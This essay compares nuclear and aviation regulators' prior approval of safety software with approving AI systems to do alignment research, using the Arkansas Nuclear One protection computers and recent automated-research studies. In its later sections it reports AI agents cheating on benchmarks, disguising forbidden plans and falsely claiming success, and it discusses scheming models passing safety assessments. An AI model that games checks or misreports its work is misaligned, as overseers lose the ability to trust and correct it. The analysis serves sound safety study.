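# Regulatory Licensing of Safety Software as a Precedent for Approving AI Judgment

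## Licences for safety software and the question of AI judgment

A computer can shut down a nuclear reactor without a human order, and on many airliners a computer converts the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Nuclear and aviation regulators let software control functions on which lives depend only after a company has persuaded them that the software is fit for the job. Permission that a regulator must give before an activity starts or a system enters service is called prior approval.

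AI companies have begun to hand parts of their research, including some safety research, to AI systems, and they largely decide for themselves when a system is ready for that work. Nuclear and aviation regulators faced a problem that looks at least superficially similar when a machine was about to take over a safety function and nobody would be able to check each of its outputs before it took effect.

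### What the software does

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, so pushing the rods into the core stops it within seconds. The reactor protection system detects dangerous conditions and does this automatically. It compares sensor readings, such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and temperature, with limits that engineers set in advance. Most designs have several redundant channels, often four, each with its own sensors. If enough channels (two out of four, say) show a reading past its limit, the system inserts the rods. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, it does this by cutting power to the mechanisms that hold the rods up, so they fall into the core under their own weight. Engineers call this automatic emergency shutdown a trip. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel after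 a trip, so other safety systems have to keep cooling it.

Older protection systems made these comparisons with analog circuits. Digital instrumentation and control uses computers instead, starting in American reactors with Arkansas Nuclear One in the 1970s. A computer can combine many readings into a quantity that no single sensor measures, such as how close the hottest fuel is to overheating. But if all four channels run the same program, one mistake in it can disable them all at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The usual remedy is diversity, which means adding a second way to perform the safety function that is unlikely to share the faults of the main one.

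In older aircraft, cables and hydraulics link the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send an electrical signal to a computer, whose flight-control software uses the signal, the airspeed and the aircraft's attitude to calculate how far each surface should move. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, brought digital fly-by-wire to airliners. Its computers also enforce limits. In normal operation, when a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, they provide roughly the most lift the wing can safely give and prevent a stall.

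### Licences, type certificates and safety cases

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the building and operation of American reactors. Each licence covers a particular plant and is based on a safety analysis that the owner submits. An owner who wants to replace an analog protection system with a digital one generally needs the NRC to amend the licence first. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the company that runs a nuclear site, and the licence requires the company to produce safety cases, which ONR's inspectors probe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a protection computer, the company might claim that the system will fail to shut down the reactor no more than once in ten thousand demands, and then set out the tests and analysis behind that figure.

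The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issue a type certificate when they find that the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller meets their airworthiness rules. Software gets no type certificate of its own, so the authorities approve it as part of the aircraft or equipment that contains it. Manufacturers usually make their case by following DO-178C, a guidance document that both authorities accept. DO-178C assigns each program a software level, from A (the most demanding) to E, according to how serious the effects of a failure could be. It relies mostly on process assurance, which is confidence based on how people specified, built and checked the software, without a measured failure rate.

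All of this is equipment approval, which permits a design or device to perform a defined function. The same agencies have also long issued operator licences, which permit a person to exercise judgment in a defined role after training and examination. The NRC licenses reactor control room operators, and the FAA and European authorities working under EASA's rules license pilots. An AI system that does research is a manufactured product, like a protection computer, but companies want it to do work closer to that of a skilled employee.

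### How much alignment research AI systems do

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims intended for them, and to check that they do. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns a system's motives, so a well-aligned system may still be too incompetent to succeed, and one that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with the criminal. Researchers build tests for deception, change a model's training to reduce it, study how models work internally and monitor what models do in use.

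The main argument for automating this work is speed. If AI systems accelerate the development of more capable AI, people working at a human pace on safety may fall behind. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, set itself the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". An AI alignment researcher here means an AI system that carries out alignment research with little or no human direction. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, has pointed out that systems capable and empowered enough to help much would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so people would already need a good deal of alignment to use them safely.

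The companies' progress is hard to establish because most of the figures are their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, though, and in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its AI research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% was at AL3 (close collaboration under human direction) or above, and none was at AL5. Mint puts the AL4 share at less than 1% in February, and The Business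 Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March, so on either account the rise took about half a year.

The 26% covers all AI research and development at Anthropic, most of which aims to make models more capable. In a sample week in July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI carried out. The Business Times reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

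On September 6, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also work on alignment. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and described its methods as preliminary.

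The one close look by outsiders came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely to human researchers using models as assistants, and saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so most people cannot inspect it. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is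 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

METR and Anthropic also read the evidence slightly differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

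For alignment research in particular, the most direct evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude agents a series of known faults to fix in small language models. There were ten faults, among them deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

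(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents for each fault, and the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

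The comparison with people was not on equal terms. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. People had also chosen the faults and validated the benchmarks, which is a large part of the work. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic called the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" to measure, even where common failures have benchmarks.

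There is also no agreed test of when a system is ready to do such research on its own. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for it and no consensus on what would be good enough.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes two ways a company might hand over control to an AI system. In a trust handoff, people put the system in a position where it could do them serious harm if it chose to, and rely on it not to. In a decision handoff, they let it decide, either formally or because the humans who must approve its choices nearly always do.

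Handoffs of trust and of decisions can both happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a program, knowing that it could hide a security hole she would never find, has handed over trust. If she also stops thinking about how to organise the program and accepts whatever Claude suggests, she has handed over decisions. In a large trust handoff, an AI system designs and aligns its own successor while executives still issue orders and see them obeyed. The essay compares a large decision handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but the vizier is the better guide to what the kingdom will do.

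Trusting an AI system and relying on its judgment call for different assurances. A system might deserve trust because it is honest and obedient, yet have aims or a tolerance for risk that would make it a poor decision-maker. The essay compares it to a candidate for chief executive who would never deceive the board but would lead the organisation in a direction the board does not want.

One reader objected that trust handoff is hard to define. If all of a company's employees acted together, they could destroy it, yet nobody would normally say that the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how well people have designed it. The essay's author found the analogy strong enough to be somewhat dissatisfied with the terms. The terms still seem useful for asking what an approval would have to cover, as long as both are treated as matters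 of degree, as they are in the essay.

Another reader raised a case close to alignment research, in which a president makes every decision himself but bases them all on briefings written by an AI system. An AI company would be in the same position if its executives decided whether to release a model based on an AI system's research finding that the model is safe. If they act on the finding without being able to check it fully, they are deferring to the AI, and people in the field still disagree about what would justify that.

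A protection computer takes over a decision too, in a limited sense, because the control rods drop without an operator's agreement, though people set the limits beforehand. Relying on it also leaves the plant exposed if it fails. Regulators worry that it will fail because of an error in the program or its specification. With an AI researcher, they would have to consider both error and the possibility that the system might deliberately conceal a result or slant its advice.

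### The argument from software to AI researchers

The case for treating software licensing as a precedent has four steps:

1. Regulators let software take over safety functions after prior approval.
2. That approval rested on five conditions: a defined function, evidence of correctness, a backup by different means, a controlled process and controlled change.
3. AI alignment researchers can meet these conditions, or substitutes for them.
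4. So prior approval could work for AI alignment researchers.

A function is defined when someone can write down what the software has to do, such as trip the reactor if coolant pressure falls below a given value, and can tell afterwards whether it did. Evidence of correctness is the testing, analysis and review that support the claim that the program does this. The backup might be a separate analog circuit or a switch that an operator can throw, so long as it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the software. A controlled process means that the developers plan and record how they specify, write and check the program, and that people who did not write it review it. Controlled change means that approval covers only the version that was assessed, so a modified version must be assessed before it enters service. This last condition would often apply to AI systems. The Indian Express, for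 example, lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

Much depends on what counts as a "substitute". If nobody can write down in advance what good alignment research looks like, a regulator might accept a substitute for a defined function, but it would have to give comparable grounds for confidence. The argument also assumes that the five conditions made the approvals work. Safety software may owe some of its record to other things, such as simple tasks or cautious engineers, and an AI researcher could then satisfy every condition and still lack something that record depended on.

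The conclusion might hold even if the claim about the five conditions is wrong. The NRC licenses reactor operators and the FAA licenses pilots without a full specification of good judgment. They rely on training, examinations, limits on the role and continuing checks, and an AI researcher might qualify that way instead.

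## The first computer allowed to shut down an American reactor

When Arkansas Power & Light applied for a licence to run Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, a pressurised-water reactor, part of the reactor's protection system was digital. Combustion Engineering, the reactor's designer, had developed the Core Protection Calculator System, a group of six minicomputers that could shut down the reactor. No American power reactor had used an online digital computer for protection before, according to *Report on Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2 Nuclear Power Plant* (1978) by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC. The committee supported the application on April 12, 1978, and the NRC licensed the plant later that year.

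The committee had discussed the system at a meeting on April 6 and 7, and the minutes and slides in ACRS (1978) include Combustion Engineering's reasons for using computers. The plant's other trips were analog, and most relied on a single measurement. In the early 1970s the NRC and the industry came to think that a protection system should also handle smaller faults, such as one control rod moving out on its own, and that in most cases it should not depend on an operator to step in. One rod out of place can concentrate power in a small part of the core while total power barely changes. Detecting this required the rods' positions and an estimate of how power was distributed, and Combustion Engineering concluded that this called for a computer. The company also expected the plant to perform better, because with a more accurate estimate of the safety margin, operators could let one quantity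 drift in an unfavourable direction as long as another made up for it.

### From sensor readings to a trip

The computers controlled two of the reactor's trips. One protects the cooling of the fuel's surface. At the hottest spots, water carries heat away from a fuel rod partly by forming small bubbles. If the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the surface, and the metal cladding overheats. Engineers measure how far away this is with the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR):

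DNBR = local heat output at which the steam film would form / actual local heat output

At Arkansas the DNBR was not supposed to fall below 1.3. The other trip limits local power density, the heat per foot of fuel rod at the hottest point in the core. Too much heat there would melt the centre of the fuel.

Each of the four main computers formed one channel and received 32 sensor readings: the speeds of four coolant pumps, four coolant temperatures, one pressure, three neutron readings from detectors stacked outside the core, and the positions of 20 control rod assemblies. Two other computers read the positions of all 81 assemblies. If one assembly strayed from its group, they sent the main computers a penalty factor, a number that worsened the calculated conditions to account for the uneven power.

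A main computer calculated the coolant flow from the pump speeds. It calculated total power in two ways, from the neutron readings and from how much the coolant heated up, and kept the higher figure. It used the three detectors to estimate how power varied up and down the core, used the rod positions to look up how power varied across it, and combined the two to find the hottest point. It then calculated the DNBR and the local power density from these results and compared each with its limit.

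A much simplified example, with illustrative numbers, shows how a trip comes about. Suppose the fuel produces 5 kilowatts per foot on average, the hottest rod runs at 1.5 times the average, and the hottest point on that rod runs at 1.6 times the rod's own average. The computer adds 10% for uncertainty:

5 × 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.1 = 13.2 kilowatts per foot

If the limit on local power density is 21 kilowatts per foot, a value of 13.2 is no reason to trip. From the pressure, temperature and flow, the computer also calculates that a steam film would form at 26.4 kilowatts per foot, so the DNBR is 26.4 / 13.2 = 2.0, above the minimum of 1.3. Then the pumps lose power and slow down. With less coolant passing the fuel, the film would form at 16.5 kilowatts per foot, and the DNBR drops to 16.5 / 13.2 = 1.25. The channel signals for a trip, and once a second channel does the same, the control rods fall.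 The local power density is still 13.2, so it would not have triggered a trip.

### Tests and open issues

The NRC's staff could apply existing design criteria and industry standards to the hardware. Software was less familiar, and they also surveyed other computer projects, including the Halden Project, a reactor research programme in Norway. They drew up 27 "positions", each setting out an issue that Arkansas Power & Light had to resolve. One led to a redesign that made the software reject unreasonable values typed in by an operator.

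Combustion Engineering tested each module of the program separately and then ran the whole program over the full range of readings it might receive. The company ran the hardware for five months in the factory and tested its resistance to earthquakes, heat, humidity and electrical noise. The computers checked themselves while running, and a channel tripped if it lost power or if the contents of its memory changed.

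Testing revealed some problems. In a later round of tests, a simulator fed live signals to the system, and engineers compared the system's outputs with predictions. Walter Lipinski, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory who advised the committee, reviewed the results in a letter that ACRS attached to its minutes. The DNBR fell outside the expected range in 16 of 36 tests with steady inputs, and the local power density did so in 6. Ten of 26 tests with changing inputs missed the criterion for time to trip. Earlier tests had also exposed two coding errors, in which a multiplication produced a number too large or too small for the computer to handle.

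The staff blamed a noisy simulator for the scatter. W. Hodges of the NRC told the committee that the system had still tripped in about a tenth of the time allowed. Engineers had then repeated the cases on a single-channel test system with steady inputs, compared the results with a separate version of the calculation written in FORTRAN, and found very small differences. Lipinski still thought the system should "pass all static and dynamic tests without explanations". He also objected that the tests with changing inputs had varied only one input at a time, though Hodges said the tests had varied all the inputs together for the most demanding case, a loss of coolant flow. The FORTRAN comparison is fairly good evidence that the program did the arithmetic correctly in those cases, but weaker evidence about rapidly changing conditions. The staff required further checks on noise once the plant started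 up.

Nobody had set a target for how reliable the system should be. Arkansas Power & Light proposed to test it every 30 days. The staff wanted significantly more frequent tests for the first six months, followed by a reliability analysis, but Lipinski pointed out that they had not said what figure the analysis should reach. Another consultant, E. P. Epler, described a design error that had left the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee without protection against one kind of power surge for about two years. The periodic tests, which were good at finding broken parts, had not revealed it.

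When the committee wrote its letter, six of the 27 positions were still open. Three needed measurements from the running plant, including a check that the computers estimated the power distribution accurately. The others concerned earthquake resistance, the optical isolators that kept electrical faults from spreading between computers, and a procedure for changing the software. J. Calvo, a staff reviewer who had listed 39 technical issues the year before, took no part in the last stage of the review, and one of his colleagues told the committee that the staff had resolved those issues without getting his agreement. The staff still concluded that the system was acceptable provided that several remaining issues, which appeared solvable, were settled, and the committee left those to the staff.

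It probably helped that the plant did not depend entirely on the computers. The staff had examined what would happen if the computers failed during each event they were supposed to handle. An analog trip would act as a backup in every case except a misplaced control rod, when the operator would have to trip the reactor by hand, as at Combustion Engineering's earlier plants. An unsigned summary among the committee's papers compares the safety of the new system with that of the old one and concludes that "it may be a standoff", because the computers provided more information about the core but were also more complicated. Its author thought the change worthwhile.

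### The data links to the plant computer

The plant also had an ordinary computer that collected readings and displayed them to the operators. Arkansas Power & Light wanted the protection computers to send it their data, so that engineers could monitor the protection computers and make more use of their calculations. The staff would allow these links only during the first startup and the startups after refuelling, when engineers needed the data to check the design. The company would have to disconnect them after each startup.

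NRC criteria require protection and control systems to be separate enough that a failure in one does not disable the other. The plant computer did not meet the standards for safety equipment. The protection computers needed extra code to send it data, and the plant computer would start each transfer by interrupting them. F. R. Naventi of the NRC told the committee that the staff had decided not to review the safety of the combined systems and so would not authorise them for routine operation.

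Lipinski thought this was inconsistent. The same software would run whether or not the links were connected, so disconnecting them would not make it simpler. That seems right about complexity, but it doesn't address the worry about interruptions. For that, Lipinski suggested a redesign in which the protection computers would start the transfers themselves. Epler was more cautious and wanted someone to study how the two systems might interact before the plant used them together.

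William Kerr, a member of the ACRS, added his own comment to the committee's letter. He called the staff's arguments "unconvincing" and urged the staff to reconsider because the extra information could make both protection and control more reliable. By then Arkansas Power & Light had agreed to disconnect the links. Kerr may well have been right about the benefits, but the staff had reviewed four computers designed to trip a reactor and would not approve a larger system that it had not reviewed.

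### A function written down beforehand

The committee and the staff argued about noise, cables and data links, but they did not have to argue about what the computers should calculate. NRC criteria required the protection system to keep the fuel within specified limits, and Combustion Engineering had turned these into a minimum DNBR and a maximum local power density. It had also specified which readings the computers would use and how to combine them. For any set of readings, an engineer could work out in advance the correct results and whether the computers should trip the reactor, and the comparison with FORTRAN depended on this.

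Defining a safety function this fully still took a lot of judgment. People had to decide which events to plan for and how much margin to leave. But they made those decisions while designing and reviewing the system, when other engineers could challenge them, and left none to the computers.

A program can follow its specification exactly and still give wrong results for the core if its formulas are poor. Combustion Engineering therefore compared the formulas with more detailed calculations for a simulated reactor, and used the differences to decide how large an allowance to add for uncertainty. The staff also wanted measurements from the real core. The plant's later technical specifications, part of its NRC licence, cite a January 1981 functional design specification for these allowances. They also state that the computers' trip values do not drift, although those of analog equipment can.

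The approval was also narrow in scope. Arkansas had a second new digital system, which monitored the core and helped the operators keep it within its operating limits. The staff did not review this system in detail because it did not trip the reactor and they did not consider it a safety system, even though operators would rely on its information.

### The error of 1982

In August 1982, Combustion Engineering notified the NRC and Arkansas Power & Light of an error in the software. San Onofre Unit 2 in California had the same error. Its operator reported in a *Licensee Event Report* (1982) that recent qualification testing had found that the "as-built" software did not match its specification. It is unclear whether the error dated from 1978 or came from later changes, parts of which the NRC was still reviewing in June 1981.

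The error was in how the main computers handled a failure of the computers that tracked the control rods. After such a failure, the main computers could no longer detect whether a single rod was out of place, so under certain conditions they were supposed to apply large penalty factors to both the DNBR and the local power density. They applied only the DNBR factor.

In the illustrative core described earlier, with the pumps at full speed, suppose that both penalties are 1.7. The local power density should be 13.2 × 1.7 = 22.4 kilowatts per foot, which is over the limit of 21, and the DNBR should be 2.0 / 1.7 = 1.18, which is under the limit of 1.3. The faulty software would leave the local power density at 13.2, but the reactor would still trip because of the low DNBR. Combustion Engineering made essentially this argument, that the DNBR trip would always come first. But if the coolant were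 colder, so that a steam film formed only at 33 kilowatts per foot, the DNBR would be 33 / 22.4 = 1.47, which is too high to cause a trip. The reactor should then trip on local power density, but the error would have disabled that trip. Combustion Engineering had to assume that nothing like this could happen in the real plant.

The following February, NRC (1983) staff wrote to Arkansas Power & Light that the company's conclusion was probably true, but that they had not reviewed the justification and doubted that the evaluation could be thorough. The protection logic was "not amenable to an evaluation or test program which can provide complete assurance" that engineers had analysed every situation in which the local power density trip might be needed. The staff did not think the error serious enough to shut the plant down, but they wanted it fixed as soon as was practical without disrupting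 operation, rather than at the next software update as the company had planned. They asked for a schedule within 30 days. In a later evaluation, apparently of the same plant, the NRC accepted a commitment to correct the error before the fifth fuel cycle.

Because the written specification required the penalty, anyone could see that leaving it out was an error, but the specification could not guarantee that anyone would notice before the software entered service. The NRC had approved the system without complete assurance in 1978, and in 1983 it let the plant keep running with a known fault, partly because it expected another trip to provide the missing protection.

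### The first standards

The Arkansas review had dealt with one system at one plant, and the staff expected more computers to follow. Criteria for analog equipment did not suit them well, so the NRC decided it needed a standard way to review digital protection systems. In July 1982, a few weeks before the penalty-factor error came to light, the American Nuclear Society and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved a joint standard for computers in nuclear safety systems. It set out a method for designing, verifying and implementing the software and for validating the complete system. Verification generally means checking the work at each stage of development against the previous stage, while validation means checking that the finished system meets its requirements. The NRC endorsed the method in 1985 in Regulatory Guide 1.152. Regulatory guides are not law, but a company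 that follows one is using an approach the staff already accepts.

Later guidance covered software verification in much more depth. When the staff returned to the subject in 1991, it was running a research programme to produce another regulatory guide. It had also identified specific licensing needs for microcomputers and for "Artificial Intelligence Systems", which then usually meant programs that applied rules written by human experts. The staff classified the whole matter as a licensing issue, reasoning that replacing analog equipment with digital was not supposed to change how safe existing plants were.

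## Whether alignment research can be defined as a function to approve

Some tasks in alignment research are almost as easy to specify as the trip function at Arkansas. A company might ask an AI system to raise a small model's score on a fixed test of honesty, and anyone could check whether the score went up. But nobody could write down the right answer beforehand if the company asked the system to design a new experiment on deception, or to judge whether all the evidence shows that a new model is safe.

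In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as they do about whether a proof is valid. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, since people recognise a picture of a bus even if they can't specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, where human judgment errs systematically.

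In an April 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For "number go up" research, a metric is enough. For research that resembles normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test those judgments with further experiments. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and Carlsmith considers their record at this fairly weak. Raising the honesty score is number-go-up research, and designing the experiment is mostly normal science. Judging whether a model is safe is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

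### Improving a score

The Claude agents that Chen and colleagues set to work on ten known faults had something close to a written function. Besides deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, the faults were:

- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- making claims that a source does not support
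- social bias
- exploiting a proxy for the user's goal (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty.

For each fault, a briefing described the behaviour to fix, named the benchmarks and gave the model's starting scores. Its rules barred agents from training on benchmark questions, copying answers from a stronger model or using a larger model to generate data. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before training began, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The trained model also had to keep its general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions.

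The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced the fault in open-ended conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

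The specification had gaps, though. A method failed the check on general abilities only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though they all made instruction-following worse, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. A company might not want a fix for sycophancy that makes its model that much worse at following instructions.

The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent retrained the same model to get a better score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a case of retraining, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. These are only the cases that the monitoring caught, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

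A benchmark is also only a proxy for the behaviour people care about. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the main experiment used several. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that it measured what it was supposed to. The agents' task was well defined largely because people had already judged which benchmarks were suitable.

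### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that no benchmark could settle. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that works on tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

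The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they abandoned the ambitious hypotheses after small tests, often on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap".

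The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. One of these, a separate copy that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in any round, and it noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so the agents seem to have shown poor judgment rather than dishonesty.

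Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI system had written them. Repeating one experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. The standards in the two studies also differed. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve on an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write a paper fit for a top conference. Even so, the same model did well when it had a score to improve and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

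Even if a later model wrote papers that experts accepted, "good enough for NeurIPS" would be a poor specification. The conference has twice sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The original authors were better judges because they had spent months on the same question. A regulator could not count on finding such a reviewer for each new piece of research.

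### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are more concerned about research that experts would accept. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They imagine a company in which each generation of AI systems helps people study the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps assess its successor.

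Researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how well each result predicts the new model's behaviour in real use, and scientists have often been wrong in such judgments. Many nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted without evidence that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

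AI systems that do research are trained partly on human approval. If the people who grade their work consistently miss some kind of mistake, training will not remove it and may even reward it, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Some may be errors a human colleague would rarely make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. AI systems can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and that research may eventually rely on arguments no human can follow.

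The assessment can go wrong even if every paper is correct as far as it goes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, which all depend on the same theory of how such models behave. Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a scheming model has a one in five chance of passing each study, an honest model always passes, and the two are equally likely to begin with. If the studies are independent, the chance that a scheming model passes all ten is

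0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

and anyone who sees ten passes can practically rule out scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, a scheming model passes every study. Its chance of passing all ten is now about 10%, and the probability that a model with ten passes is scheming is

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

An assessor who overlooked the shared theory would be wrong by a factor of almost a million. Copies of one AI model may also share errors, and so may human reviewers.

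In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, they could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

Much of this is reasoning about future systems, and the evidence about present ones is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. AI systems do produce misleading work, then, but people caught it in these tests. In Kirgis and colleagues' study too, the experts and the AI reviewers saw the main flaws, though both papers were so bad that this is little evidence about subtler errors. The point about combining evidence is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require AI researchers to make any particular mistake and applies to human research as well.

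Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks companies should first automate the research that experiments can check, then use a great deal of it to improve methods for evaluating the rest. For example, AI researchers could test ways of breaking a hard judgment into easier ones, or study how models work internally. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that an AI researcher at the level of top human experts would not require major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test.

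Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same research but see two unsolved problems in it. Training an AI system on questions with known answers might make it better at questions without them, but nobody can measure that improvement directly. Breaking a judgment into parts leaves smaller judgments to make, such as how relevant one experiment is to the new model. Someone must then combine the answers, allowing for what they have in common.

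### Conditions for deference

If people cannot fully check an AI system's research, they might still have reasons to rely on the system that produced it. Ryan Greenblatt sets out what those reasons could be in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He is mainly concerned with full deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle other serious risks and decide on strategy. Such a system would have to meet roughly these conditions:

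- It is not scheming or trying to seize power.
- It works faithfully and effectively on messy, open-ended problems even when people can't check the result.
- Its judgment is about as good as that of top human experts in safety research.
- It lets the people in charge modify it or shut it down.
- It stays this way through the equivalent of years or decades of human work, with many copies running at once.

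These conditions describe the researcher but don't define what correct research would look like. Greenblatt calls the level of top human experts a reasonable target but admits that nobody really knows what would be enough. He would test for that level by observing behaviour, once people had ruled out scheming and other reasons a model might behave differently in a test. The tests would then have to support conclusions about tasks that nobody could have checked, at a scale that would be impractical to test in advance. He expects the tests to help improve a system but not to give a high level of assurance.

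He also considers an emergency in which a company has little time and cannot get more. He would have it defer to AI judgment once that looked better than the alternatives, even though the risk might then be extreme. The NRC, by contrast, can refuse an application for a protection system and leave the old equipment in place, so it need not accept a system merely because waiting looks worse.

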